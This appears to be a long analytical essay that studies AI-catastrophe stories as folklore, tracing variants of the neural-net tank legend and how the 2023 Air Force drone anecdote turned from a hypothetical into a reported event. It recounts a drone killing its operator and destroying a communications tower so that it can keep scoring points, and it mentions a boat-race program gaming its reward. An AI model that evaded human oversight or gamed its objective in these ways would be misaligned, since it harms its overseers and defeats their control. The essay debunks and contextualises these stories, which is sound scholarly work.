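# How stories of AI catastrophe spread and change online, studied as folklore

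## Legends, variants and ostension: the folklorist's terms

Stories of AI catastrophe are accounts in which an AI system does great harm, or nearly does, because it acts in ways its makers did not intend. People tell them on forums and podcasts and in talks, news reports and novels, and the details change from one telling to the next. Folklorists study material of this sort, the tales, sayings and customs that people pass to one another without an official version to keep them fixed. They gather as many tellings of a story as they can find, compare them, and look at what people do after hearing it. They have mostly studied stories about ghosts, murderers and poisoned food, but the same method can be used for stories about AI with little adjustment.

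Most of the AI stories rest on the claim that a developer builds a very capable system, the system pursues aims nobody meant to give it, and people cannot stop it. In the most severe versions, humanity dies out or permanently loses control over its own future, outcomes called existential risks. Technical researchers study the same claim. They call the unintended aims or behaviour misalignment, test models for it, try out ways of preventing it and argue over how likely it is to end badly. A folklorist can describe how the story spreads without taking a side in that argument. Calling the story a legend takes no side either, because in folklore studies the word does not mean "false".

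### Legend and its neighbours

A legend is a story set in the real world that people tell as true or possibly true, and tellers and listeners debate whether it is. The setting separates it from myth. Clarke, Parkes-Nield and colleagues cite the folklorist Gillian Bennett on this difference in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on contemporary legend. Bennett describes myths as sacred narratives that teach a religion's truths, whereas a legend happens in the familiar world and seems to inform the listener about it.

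Fiction differs from legend in that teller and audience understand beforehand that the story is invented. If someone reads a novel about a murderous computer and later passes the plot on as something that happened to an engineer in Ohio, the retelling is a legend, whatever the novelist intended. Similarly, Tom Mould, another folklorist whom Clarke and colleagues cite, holds that a deliberately invented news item is not a legend when its inventor tells it but becomes one when people who find it credible pass it on.

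Rumour is harder to separate from legend. Jan Harold Brunvand, who made the urban legend famous in the 1980s, treated rumours as unverified reports without a plot. Tangherlini (2017), in *Toward a Generative Model of Legend*, regards rumour as legend in a state of hyperactive transmission. In his model, a full legend introduces a community, a threat to it, a strategy someone tries against the threat, and the outcome. Many rumours stop at the threat, leaving listeners to work out what to do.

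His example is Pizzagate, the invented 2016 story that senior Democrats ran a child-sex ring from the basement of a Washington pizza restaurant. In December of that year Edgar Welch, a 28-year-old from North Carolina, went there heavily armed to free the children. He fired three shots, found no children and no basement, and surrendered. Tangherlini suggests that the story's lack of an ending may help explain why Welch went, which is a reasonable guess about one man.

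Pizzagate was also a conspiracy theory, a story that explains events by the secret plotting of a group. Folklorists often count such theories as a branch of legend. According to *Conspiracy Narratives as a Type of Social Myth*, a pervading distrust of the political system sets them apart. A story of AI catastrophe doesn't need plotters, since the harm comes from a machine that nobody meant to build that way. But a teller can easily add a company that knows about the danger and keeps quiet.

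### Why a legend may be true

Older definitions of legend required belief. *Legends and Tall Tales* describes the legend as a traditional oral narrative, with remarkable or supernatural elements, that its teller and many members of the teller's society regard as true. Before the 1960s, scholars commonly also assumed that the believers were wrong. Neither requirement held up well. Brunvand noticed that not everyone who tells contemporary legends always takes them literally, and that some people tell them as jokes. The American folklorist Bill Ellis objected that assuming falsehood insults the intelligence of those who pass the stories on. Elliott Oring had already proposed a weaker condition, which Clarke and colleagues adopt, that a legend must make people consider whether it is true, even if they decide it is not.

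A true story can meet that condition as easily as a false one. In *Ostension and Criminal Legends*, a study of horror stories among young Estonians, Kalmre notes that scholars accept that crimes like those in legends do happen. The stories count as folklore because they have a traditional structure, repeat familiar motifs and are hard to check. A story's form also does not reveal whether it is true. Tangherlini compares Pizzagate, an invented scandal, with Bridgegate, a real plot in which political operatives closed lanes leading to a New Jersey bridge in 2013. Stories about Pizzagate quickly settled into a stable pattern, while those about Bridgegate stayed messy until journalism replaced them. Two cases are too few to establish that a stable pattern is a sign of invention.

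Folklorists say that belief defines the legend, but Oring himself later argued (1990) that the wider context of any legend they collect is their own disbelief. If they suspended it, the same stories would become news. The objection has some force outside universities too. *Why Do Urban Legends Go Viral?* (2016) acknowledges that "urban legend" is a synonym for a false belief in ordinary speech, and Ellis has compared the cry of "urban legend" with the later cry of "fake news". Calling stories about AI legends therefore risks dismissing them because of the label alone, even though some describe documented tests. To avoid this, a writer can use "legend" only to describe how a story circulates, and check what happened separately against the records.

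### Variants and motifs

A variant is one recorded telling of a story that exists in several versions, and a motif is a small element that recurs across them. In the vanishing hitchhiker, one of the best documented contemporary legends, a driver picks up a young woman who disappears during the journey and leaves a belonging behind. The driver tries to return it and learns that she died years ago. Clarke and colleagues mention a variant with a horse and cart, and Mormon variants in which the meeting has deep religious significance. The vanishing passenger and the belonging she leaves are motifs, which persist while the vehicle and the meaning change.

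Listeners help keep legends stable. When a teller strays from the version others know, somebody usually interrupts with a correction, and a teller who insists may lose their turn to speak. Tangherlini connects this habit with the law of self-correction, which the folklorist Walter Anderson named in 1923. Memory and expectation, by contrast, change the story, as details drop out, grow sharper or shift towards what the teller already believes. Psychologists call these changes levelling, sharpening and assimilation.

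### Ostension

People sometimes act out legends as well as tell them. Linda Dégh and Andrew Vázsonyi named this ostension in their 1983 article "Does the Word 'Dog' Bite?". They took the word from semiotics, the study of signs, where it means showing a thing instead of describing it. Tolbert and Gramigna (2024), in *Res Ipsa*, repeat Umberto Eco's example of someone who holds up a packet of cigarettes to ask for cigarettes. Dégh and Vázsonyi extended the idea to actions. On their account, somebody who commits the crime that a legend describes has retold the legend by performing it.

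They illustrated the kinds of ostension with a visit to a haunted house. If a real ghost appears, that is ostension proper. If a prankster dresses up and fools the visitors, it is pseudo-ostension, a hoax that makes the legend appear to have come true. If nervous visitors mistake a noise or a shadow for the ghost, it is quasi-ostension, in which people interpret an ambiguous event as an instance of a known legend. A visitor who saw nothing may later claim to have seen the ghost (false ostension), and a storyteller may retell someone else's encounter as their own (proto-ostension). In later usage, which owes much to Ellis, plain "ostension" mostly means acting out a shared story.

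Poisoned Halloween sweets are the classic case, and the 1983 article begins with them. Americans had long warned one another that strangers put poison or blades in the sweets children collect door to door. Dégh and Vázsonyi thought reports of such attacks were common enough to suggest that the warnings had begun to produce the crime, by giving disturbed people a model to follow. The evidence is against them. Joel Best, a sociologist at the University of Delaware, searched 25 years of Halloween coverage in three large newspapers and found no case of a stranger's sweets killing or seriously injuring a child. By the time of WNYC's *Why the urban legend of contaminated Halloween candy won't disappear* (2023), his records went back to 1958 and still showed no such case, though he grants that nobody can prove it has never happened.

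In the one real poisoning, in 1974, Ronald Clark O'Bryan, a father in Texas, put cyanide in the Halloween sweets of his son Timothy, whose life he had insured. Ellis (2019) recounts in *Death by Folklore* that O'Bryan hoped the legend would send the police after an anonymous maniac. The plan failed, and the state executed him. The folklorist Sylvia Grider described him as the only American criminal to have carried an urban legend through to murder. Under the 1983 scheme, though, the crime looks closer to pseudo-ostension, because he was trying to use the legend to disguise a murder for money.

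Quasi-ostension accounts for the rest. *Halloween Sadism*, Best's running record of the evidence, lists the deaths that people first blamed on tampered sweets. Later reports gave a different explanation for every one, including a small boy who died after getting into his uncle's heroin. The legend did change behaviour, mostly among cautious people. Hospitals began to x-ray sweets, shopping malls invited families to collect them from shop to shop, and in a 2011 poll 24 per cent of parents with young children were concerned about poison.

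Sorting an event into one of these kinds requires knowing what happened, and sometimes nobody does. Ellis faced this problem with the 1982 murder of a young couple near Logan, Ohio, which many residents blamed on a satanic cult. Two years later he set out four possibilities: a cult had sacrificed them; the killers had imitated legends about cults; killers with some other motive had planted cult-like details; or the police and the press had used the legend to interpret an unrelated crime. He thought the last two more likely. By then a court had sentenced the girl's stepfather to death, but he later won his appeal and went free.

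In 2008 a prisoner named Chester McKnight pleaded guilty to the Logan killings and described acting on a drug-fuelled impulse, with no cult involved, which seemed to confirm that the case was quasi-ostension. But Ellis suggests that the confession may itself be proto-ostension. McKnight had earlier offered to confess to a different murder, which he could not have committed because he was in jail at the time, and his account of the Logan killings resembled stock cautionary tales about teenagers and drugs.

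Tolbert and Gramigna take the difficulty further by asking who decides whether the ghost was real. They also object that a copycat crime cannot show anyone the original crime, so the folklorists' "ostension" has little to do with the semioticians'. This dispute over terms matters little for the study of AI stories, because the acts can be examined whatever they are called. The question about the ghost is important, however, because when an AI system does something strange and a reporter presents it as the old story come true, "quasi-ostension" is the right label only if the system was in fact doing something else.

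### What changed online

Folklorists used to reconstruct a story's path from the few tellings that someone had written down, but many online tellings have a date and a name attached. Slender Man, a tall, spectral figure in a black suit who preys on children, first appeared on 10 June 2009, when Eric Knudsen posted two altered photographs to the Something Awful forum for a contest to fake paranormal images. Other users added their own sightings. Jeffrey Tolbert called the process reverse ostension, because the participants were inventing experiences and assembling them into a body of stories that resembled an existing legend.

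Two girls in Wisconsin later stabbed a classmate and said they had feared Slender Man's revenge if they did not. When the Estonian Literary Museum collected school lore in 2017 and 2018, a thirteen-year-old in Tallinn passed on the stabbing as a true story from a friend. In her variant the victim died, though the real victim survived. The change is easy to spot because the first Slender Man post is dated and the crime is well documented.

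The earliest version of a story that survives online may not be the first telling, because people still do much of their retelling aloud. Kalmre describes a boy in the Estonian town of Põlva who had heard horror stories about a white van in another town. He saw a man with a van, became frightened and ran away. He told a friend, the story gained alarming details as it passed from boy to boy, and a relative eventually put it on social media. The viral post described a masked man two metres tall who was driving around town to kidnap a schoolboy. If the police and a newspaper had not made inquiries, the post would have been the only record of the story.

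A person who retells a story aloud almost inevitably changes it, but a forwarded e-mail arrives word for word, so exact copies now circulate alongside altered retellings. People can also refer to a story without retelling it. Armstrong and Ruths (2020), in *Legends*, studied famous old posts on the discussion site Reddit and found that users keep them from being forgotten by referring back to them. Even when the original is one click away, readers may see the reference without opening it.

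Finally, platforms influence which version of a story people see. In 1907 the song collector Cecil Sharp named three factors in how folk material is passed on: continuity, variation and selection. Audiences used to do the selecting by repeating what they liked. Ranking software now does some of it, and users trade theories about how to get it to rank their posts higher. On TikTok, a belief spread that the meaningless tag #xyzbca makes videos more visible, and about 30 million videos now use it.

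Since the early 2020s, scholars have used the term "algorithmic folklore" for beliefs of this kind about algorithms, and also for folklore that algorithms help to make. In July 2023, a Reddit user set a trap for gaming websites that seemed to be turning forum posts into articles automatically. The user wrote an excited post about "Glorbo", a made-up new feature of the game World of Warcraft, and openly wished in it that a bot-run news site would write about the feature. Within hours, and quite possibly without any human retelling the joke, one such site published an article reporting that players were eagerly awaiting Glorbo.

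## Tracing a story's variants: the neural network said to have detected tanks

Older stories about AI left a much less complete record than the Glorbo joke, because they spread through classrooms, conferences and textbooks. The best studied of them concerns the US Army and a neural network, a program that learns to sort examples by adjusting a large set of numerical weights. In its usual form, researchers train the network to distinguish photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods. The network scores perfectly, then fails on new photographs. Eventually someone notices that the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

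Although nobody gets hurt in this story, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, used it in 2008 as a small-scale example of a larger danger, a system that passes its makers' tests while doing something they never intended. He admitted that he had never found an original source. The essayist Gwern Branwen searched for one and concluded that the events probably never happened. Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* gathers more than two dozen tellings and allusions, enough to study the story the way folklorists study legends such as the vanishing hitchhiker.

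The comparison takes five steps: collect dated tellings, code the motifs in each, separate the parts that stay the same from the parts that change, use shared peculiarities to work out who copied whom, and look for the earliest source.

### Seven tellings side by side

The earliest full printed version that Branwen found is in a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, and his brother Stuart. Later tellers include the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, Gordon Rugg in a guide to statistics, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in a filmed reminiscence, Blay Whitby in a beginner's guide to AI, and Tomaso Poggio of MIT, who told it to a New York Times reporter. Their accounts differ on most details.

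| Telling | What the network told apart | Misleading cue | Passed a first test on unseen photos? | Who found the error | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus 1992 | Woods with and without tanks | Weather | Yes | The researchers | In a further test with new photos |
| Hayles 2006 | Real tanks and plywood cutouts | Weather | No | Not stated | In a further test with new photos |
| Rugg 2007 | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Weather | Yes | The researchers | After a failed demonstration to the military |
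| Yudkowsky 2008 | Forest with and without tanks | Weather | Yes | The Pentagon | In its own tests, after delivery |
| Minsky 2011 | Forest with and without tanks | Film development | Not stated | The researchers | A few hours after training |
| Whitby 2012 | Scenes with and without tanks | Angle of shadows, morning or afternoon | Not stated | The researchers | When the network reported a tank that was completely out of sight |
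| Poggio 2017 | American and Russian tanks | Weather | Not stated | Analysts | Not stated, only "later" |

A simple measure puts a number on the disagreement between any two of them:

distance = features on which the two tellings differ ÷ features that both state

The result is 0 if the two tellings agree on every feature that both state and 1 if they agree on none. The Dreyfus and Yudkowsky tellings both fill all five columns and disagree about who found the error and when, so their distance is 2/5, or 0.4. Rugg and Poggio are the closest pair. Both state three of the same features. In both, the network sorts friendly tanks from enemy ones and the error is attributed to the weather, but they differ on who found the error, so their distance is 1/3, or 0.33. Hayles and Minsky differ on all three features that both state, so their distance is 1.

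Hayles's and Minsky's versions are still recognisably the same story because they share elements that hardly ever change and are not in the table: an army, tanks, photographs, a perfect score, and a difference in the light that has nothing to do with tanks. Even these occasionally change. Chris Brew, one of Branwen's informants, remembers hearing the story in 1984 about pigeons instead of a neural network, and in 2015 a Reddit user told a version in which missile sensors had learned to recognise German trees.

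The Dreyfus version is the most central of the seven, with an average distance of 0.49 from the other six. Rugg's follows at 0.60, while Hayles, Minsky and Whitby are the outliers at 0.75. The Dreyfus version is also the oldest, so this is what one would expect if the others descend from it or from something very like it. The evidence is weak, though, because a late telling assembled from the most common motifs would look just as central. With only five features, one coding decision can also change a distance considerably. If Poggio's "analysts" count as researchers, his distance from Rugg drops from 0.33 to 0.

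The versions differ most in how the failure is discovered, and some tellers use the discovery to make the failure more serious. In Minsky's version, the researchers are embarrassed within hours. In Rugg's, they fail in front of the officers they want funding from. In a version told in a 2002 computing lecture at Rice University, the network controlled unmanned tanks intended for Desert Storm, the 1991 war against Iraq. During field tests, the tanks did nothing on bright days and fired wildly in haze.

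The moral also changes, usually to support what the teller was already arguing. The Dreyfus brothers use the story to argue that a network must resemble a human brain, down to its upbringing, before it will generalise as people do. Hayles uses it to show that machines may categorise the world differently from people. Branwen adds that tellers often confuse overfitting, where a network memorises its training pictures and fails on any others, with dataset bias, where it learns a real pattern that holds only in that collection. In some versions, the network first succeeds on unseen photographs from the same batch, so it has not merely memorised and the fault is dataset bias. Versions without this test don't make clear which fault occurred.

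### Who copied whom

Two people are much less likely to come up with the same joke by chance than the same motif. Neil Fraser (1998) put a version online in which the researchers take 200 photographs and lock half of them in a vault. The network passes its test, but a suspicious Pentagon orders new pictures, and the network fails on them. He ends by calling the military the "proud owner" of a multi-million dollar computer that can tell whether it is sunny. Linda Null and Julia Lobur's textbook on computer architecture, first published in 2003, also has 200 photographs, half of them "secret", a suspicious Pentagon, and a government that ends up the proud owner of an expensive network for telling sunny days from cloudy ones. Either the textbook draws on Fraser, directly or at second hand, or both draw on an earlier text that has disappeared.

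The distance measure would not capture this. The versions from Fraser, the textbook and Yudkowsky match on all five of the table's features, so they are at distance 0 from one another, but Yudkowsky's doesn't include the joke.

The weather in the photographs is another clue to how the versions are related. In the Dreyfus version the tanks stood in sunshine, whereas Fraser, Null and Lobur, and Yudkowsky all put them under cloud. The switch doesn't affect the plot, so tellers have little reason to make it deliberately, and agreement on it suggests a common source. However, two people could easily misremember the detail in the same way independently. A group of chemists writing in 1994 kept the tanks in the sun and credited the BBC programme *Horizon*. Their version may have come from Dreyfus through television, since he seems to have told the story in a different documentary in 1991. A book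 on data analysis from 2000 repeated the chemists' wording almost exactly.

People who copied the story also dropped the words that marked it as doubtful. Fraser warned that it might be apocryphal, but the textbook states as fact that the US military carried out the project. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who tried to trace the source in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), found that Hubert Dreyfus had done the same with his own account. The 1992 article introduces the story as "the legend of" an early application of neural networks. A book Dreyfus published that year repeats nearly the same passage without those three words.

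The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the story as Incident 29, *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*. The entry keeps the qualifier "potentially apocryphal" but undermines it in the standard fields, which list the US government as both the alleged developer of the system and the party it harmed. The supporting document, *Report 422*, is Branwen's essay.

### The search for a first telling

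Branwen was struck by how quickly the citations run out. Tellers either call the story apocryphal or cite someone recent, often Dreyfus, who cites nobody. Real events usually leave some record, even when the stories about them are distorted. For example, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, hoped in their 1955 proposal that ten researchers could make a significant advance on at least one problem in two months. People often distort this into the claim that they expected one student to solve computer vision over a summer. Nobody has found a comparable document for the tank story.

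Minsky's version sounds better sourced than it is. He told it straight after a story about a friend in Italy whose machine could tell Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students. Minsky said he had looked through the scores himself and spotted the notes in the corner of the page that gave the answer away. For the tank story, he gave no names or date and said only that it happened at "one of our research institutions".

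Another reader had suggested that the story came from a set of military images collected at Fort Carson, Colorado, in November 1993, but Kaufman ruled this out because the story was already in print by 1992. He also suspected that the story was invented, partly because it lets the audience feel superior to experts, and partly because nobody who had worked on such a project had come forward to correct it. He had assumed that any real project must date from the 1980s. In 2017 a reader pointed him to a 1964 paper by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, and he conceded that he had been looking in the wrong decade.

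In February 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin e-mailed Yudkowsky to say that the story came from him. The forum thread *machine learning and unintended consequences* reproduces the message. Fredkin wrote that about half a century earlier he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker described training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said afterwards that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but did not say that anyone had checked.

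Branwen connects this meeting with Kanal and Randall, who worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. In a 1991 foreword, Kanal recalled that the method worked so well that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports. The agency then gave the promised funding to a rival approach. He mentioned no embarrassing failure. A failure like the one in the legend also looks technically unlikely, because the group's 1962 preliminary study describes removing absolute brightness from the images before recognition begins.

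From this evidence, Branwen reconstructs how a question became a story about a real failure. Kanal and Randall present their early results, and Fredkin asks about brightness. Nobody there can answer him. Someone who likes the point repeats it, but describes the possible flaw as an actual one. Because the project is secret, no rebuttal appears. The anecdote now has a punchline but almost no plot, so tellers invent the rest, including how the researchers discovered the flaw. Finally, Dreyfus publishes one version, and careful writers correct their own tellings to match it, much as listeners do under Anderson's law of self-correction.

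The reconstruction is plausible and fits the dates, but much of it is conjecture. Fredkin named neither the speaker nor the paper. He was recalling a remark from fifty years earlier, and he could have heard the finished legend in the meantime and fitted his memory to it. His description also doesn't perfectly match the Philco work, since Kanal wrote that his group set the weights by statistical methods instead of by repeated training. Other people were working on the problem too. A declassified study, *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, lists "Tanks-Versus-Background Experiments" along with an adaptive learning program, which sounds closer to a trained network. The story probably began as an objection to tank-recognition research in the 1960s. Nobody has produced evidence that any network ever made the mistake, though it remains possible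 that one did.

### Family trees and networks

Seven tellings and five features are few enough to compare by hand. In *The Phylogeny of Little Red Riding Hood*, Tehrani (2013) compared 58 tales from 33 populations on 72 plot features, such as whether the victim is one child or several and how the villain disguises his voice. He wanted to test a claim of the historic-geographic school, which began in the late nineteenth century. The school sorted a tale's variants by region and date to try to recover the original, assuming that widespread forms were probably ancient. Critics objected that it defined tale types by only one or two motifs, that European tales dominated its collections, and that oral tales change too freely to have lines of descent.

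Tehrani used methods from biology. One program searches for the family tree that explains the features of all the tales with the fewest changes, and it groups tales by the innovations they share. The retention index then measures how much of the similarity among the tales comes from shared descent. It is 1 if descent explains all of the similarity, and it falls towards 0 as borrowing, loss and independent invention explain more. The tales scored 0.72, compared with averages of 0.59 for 21 earlier sets of cultural data and 0.61 for 21 sets of biological data.

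Little Red Riding Hood and The Wolf and the Kids, in which a wolf tricks young goats into opening the door, formed separate families. Most of the African tales grouped with The Wolf and the Kids. One Ibo tale from Nigeria did not, which supports its collector's belief that it was a translation of the European fairy tale. The finer detail is much less certain. The program found 5,740 equally economical trees, and when Tehrani repeatedly resampled the features at random, the Little Red Riding Hood family reappeared only 62 per cent of the time.

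Much of the trouble came from East Asian tales about a tiger who poses as a grandmother, which share episodes with both families. Tehrani concluded that they probably blend the two. When he removed them, the figure rose from 62 to 83 per cent. He had also used a second technique that handles blending better. It starts from pairwise distances, much like those calculated above for the tank story, and draws a net instead of a tree wherever the distances suggest conflicting relationships between tales.

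Some versions of the tank story combine details from others. In *New Dark Age*, the writer James Bridle describes 200 photographs with half held back, as Fraser does, but puts the tanks in sunshine, as the Dreyfus brothers do. The tank photographs come from the morning and the empty ones from a cloudy afternoon, which recalls Whitby. Bridle's version appears to have at least two parents, so it would not fit a tree that gives each telling only one.

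Stubbersfield and Tehrani (2013), in *Expect the Unexpected*, made the first computer-built family tree of a contemporary legend, "Bloody Mary", so the approach isn't limited to old fairy tales. They found that the legend's counterintuitive elements survived retelling no better or worse than its ordinary ones. For the tank story, though, most of the evidence is missing. One of Branwen's readers heard it from a lecturer in 1990, another person remembers it from MIT classes in about 1997, and nobody wrote down either telling at the time. If two surviving texts both come from a lost lecture, one can look like a copy of the other. Graça da Silva and Tehrani (2016), in *Comparative phylogenetic analyses uncover the ancient roots of Indo-European folktales*, describe a similar lack of historical data as an obstacle. Another obstacle they describe is the later spread of tales between peoples, which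 hides the older pattern.

Independent invention causes a different kind of error. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, once had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol. They photographed one box at a time, each holding a single class, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. His classifier performed surprisingly well until a map of the image regions it used showed that it relied on the bubbles rather than the insects. Without Dietterich's name, anyone coding motifs would classify this account as a variant of the tank story with insects in place of tanks. But it happened separately, to someone who already knew the legend.

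Family trees also need complete tellings, which people online seldom provide. A post about Pizzagate may contain one character and one accusation. In *An automated pipeline for the discovery of conspiracy and conspiracy theory narrative*, Tangherlini, Shahsavari and colleagues (2020) therefore assembled the story from fragments. Their software broke sentences from 17,498 forum posts into pairs of people, places or things joined by a relation, such as e-mails "stolen from" John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman. It merged different names for the same character and kept the verbs that appeared between two characters far more often than in the posts as a whole. Together, these relations map a story that no single post tells in full. The software recovered about 84 per cent of the relations in Pizzagate and 83 per cent of those in the Bridgegate scandal, as measured against diagrams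 drawn by hand at the New York Times.

The maps had different shapes, though they cover only two cases. Pizzagate linked Democratic politics, the Podesta family, a restaurant, child trafficking, and Satanism only through believers' reading of e-mails that WikiLeaks had published. When the researchers deleted the WikiLeaks links, the network split into separate pieces. Bridgegate's characters all belonged to New Jersey politics, and their network stayed connected even without one of the central conspirators.

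Such a map would suit a sprawling online story about an AI company better than it would the tank story. The software ignores the order of events, which matters in the tank story because the network has to succeed before it fails. Dates are also unreliable on forums, where users constantly repost and quote one another, so the map is little help in finding out who said something first.

### Whether to go on telling it

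Branwen thinks people should stop telling the story. He accepts that dataset bias is real and lists cases, including a classifier that identified fish by the boat they were photographed on and another that identified hospitals by markings on their x-rays. But he argues that the legend exaggerates the danger. Writing mainly about the image classifiers of 2017, he points out that developers routinely even out brightness, train on altered copies of each picture, and start from networks already trained on over a million varied photographs. They can also check which part of an image drives the answer. In a 2011 test he cites, the accuracy of a classifier trained on cars from one collection fell from 57 to 36 per cent when it was tested on cars from another. That is a serious loss, but the classifier had still learned something about cars, whereas the network in the legend does no better than guessing.

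Branwen's other objection, which matters more for AI risk, is that the legend makes AI failures seem obvious, rather funny, and easy for a person to diagnose by looking at two piles of photographs. He worries more about systems with the wrong goal, such as a program that was supposed to win a boat race and instead circled endlessly to hit targets for points. Better data does not fix such a fault, and a more capable system will exploit it more thoroughly.

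People who still tell the story usually defend it as a parable. Fraser wrote that its truth "doesn't really matter" because it illustrates the problem so well. The documentation for SANN's *Tanks A Lot!*, a teaching project with small robot tanks, calls it an urban myth but tells it anyway, in a version with Soviet and American tanks and millions of dollars wasted. There is some evidence that the parable can be useful, so Branwen's complaint that the legend gives researchers nothing to work with is a little too strong. In 2017 two developers, Henderson and Rothe, quoted Yudkowsky's version to explain why they had built a tool for inspecting image classifiers, and then tried the tool on a picture of a tank. The classifier's result changed when they covered the treads but not when they covered the sky.

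But retellings often drop the label, as Null and Lobur's textbook did, and students who read the story there cannot tell that it is a parable. Dietterich knew the legend and still made the mistake it warns about when photographing insects. A lecturer could teach the lesson with his story instead, which has the same plot, a named witness and his own remedy of always photographing the specimens in random order.

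## How a hypothetical or a test comes to be told as an event

If Branwen's reconstruction is right, somebody retold Fredkin's question about brightness as a failure that had really happened, but nobody recorded the change. Three recent AI stories changed in a similar way in public, and enough documents survive to trace each one. They are about a military drone that kills its operator, a chatbot that hires a person to get past a security check, and a model that blackmails the man about to switch it off.

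### How messages change along a chain

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett published the classic experiments on retelling in 1932. In one series, a British participant read a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", and wrote it out from memory. The next participant read that version and wrote out their own, and so on. The story grew shorter and more English. Canoes turned into boats, and the ghosts, which made little sense to the participants, tended to disappear.

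In the 1940s Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, two American psychologists interested in wartime rumours, ran similar chains with pictures. One person described a picture to someone who couldn't see it, who then described it to the next person. After five or six retellings, the tellers had dropped about 70 per cent of the details (levelling). They made the remaining details more prominent (sharpening) and changed the story to fit what they expected (assimilation). In the best-known picture, a white man holding a razor argues with a Black man on a subway train. In more than half of the chains, at least one teller said the Black man was holding the razor.

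An AI story can change in all three ways at once. A teller levels it by leaving out "in a test". The machine's threat then stands out more, and a teller who imagines that machines want to live may give that as the motive.

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, used the same design to study information about a danger. They ran 15 chains of up to ten German speakers. The topic was triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent that only one participant had heard of. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six press articles on its benefits and harms, then discussed it with a second person for as long as they liked. The second person discussed it with a third, and so on. From the recordings, the researchers listed 61 pieces of information and followed each one down the chains.

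Most of the information disappeared. In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 of the pieces. Thirteen reached the second conversation, and three, all distorted, reached the end. Speakers also introduced seven new pieces, of which two survived. Different chains kept different information. One focused on Greenpeace protests, for example, and another on breast-feeding. On average, 53 per cent of the pieces in one chain's first conversation were missing from another chain's, rising to 87 per cent by the tenth conversation.

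The tone lasted better than the facts. Coders marked each sentence as alarming, reassuring or neutral, and the researchers fitted a curve to each count:

share of alarming statements left at position p = p^(−0.62)

share of reassuring statements left at position p = p^(−0.96)

By the tenth position, these curves leave about 24 per cent of the alarming statements and 11 per cent of the reassuring ones. Listeners also moved their own opinion a little under half the distance towards the message they heard:

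new opinion = old opinion + 0.45 × (alarm in the message − old opinion)

Both quantities run from 0 to 1, and the alarm in a message is the alarming share of its non-neutral statements. A listener who starts at 0.4 and hears a message at 0.8 therefore moves to 0.58. When people passed the message on, they tended to tilt it towards their own opinion, though the correlation was fairly weak (0.25). In simulated chains of 50 people, these two effects could turn even a balanced message almost entirely alarming or reassuring.

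The experiment doesn't show that stories always get scarier. Its participants were already rather worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics, at about 0.65 on average, and in the simulations a calm group makes the message more reassuring. The experiment also doesn't show that caveats are lost more easily than other information, because the researchers did not count them separately, and the kinds of information they did compare disappeared at similar rates. Finally, only the first reader saw the articles, whereas someone who retells an AI story online can usually look up the source.

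### The drone that killed its operator

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on the future of air combat, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. The society published a summary of his talk, and The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was ...* quotes that summary at length. In it, a drone has to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human giving the final go-ahead. The drone earns points for each site it destroys, so when the operator refuses permission, it kills the operator. Its trainers then teach it that killing the operator loses it points, so it destroys the communications tower the operator uses to hold it back.

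The society called this a "simulated test" and quoted Hamilton describing it as something that had happened: "We were training it in simulation". On 2 June the society added a notice in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". He said the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to, since the outcome was plausible anyway.

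The most important qualifier, "hypothetical", was lost before any journalist took up the story. If the society quoted Hamilton accurately, he left it out himself and described other people's thought experiment as something "we" had done. This is close to what folklorists call proto-ostension, in which a storyteller claims someone else's encounter as their own, although in this case no encounter had taken place. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, gave a slightly different explanation, saying that Hamilton's comments "were taken out of context" and that he had meant them as an anecdote. That fits poorly with the quotations, which are in the past tense and hard to read as hypothetical.

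Online retellings then dropped more of the context. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reproduces a tweet that begins by stating that the Air Force "trained an AI drone" to destroy missile sites. The tweet's text never mentions a simulation, although the attached screenshot does. *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone ...* (Tuquero, 2023) describes an Instagram video that the post attributed to Philip DeFranco, a YouTuber who comments on the news. The speaker kept the word "simulations" but said the drone killed its "operators", in the plural.

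| Stage | What the drone story was | What had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Before the talk | A thought experiment from outside the military | |
| Hamilton's talk, as the society quoted it | Something "we" did in simulation | "Hypothetical", and the outside origin |
| The tweet | Something the Air Force did | "Simulation", except in the screenshot |
| The Instagram video | Simulations in which the drone killed operators | The single operator |

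The plot itself gave reasons for doubt. The War Zone asked how a drone that needed human approval to fire could attack anyone without it, and why its designers had relied on deducting points to discourage an attack on their own side instead of making one impossible. The Air Force's denial does not quite prove that no such test took place. Full Fact could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners might have run, and the War Zone pointed out that a press office at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at a base in Florida. But neither has produced evidence of such a test, and the man who told the story has withdrawn it.

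The correction came within about ten days of the talk and appeared where many people would have looked. The War Zone rewrote its headline, and Tuquero rated the claim False for the fact-checking site PolitiFact on 5 June. But the older version persisted. The War Zone's article still opens with the officer's statement that a drone attacked its controllers in a simulated test, and its web address still contains the words "full Terminator". The Instagram video went up on the same day as the society's notice. Both fact-checks date from the story's first days, so they don't show what has happened to it since.

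### The chatbot and the TaskRabbit worker

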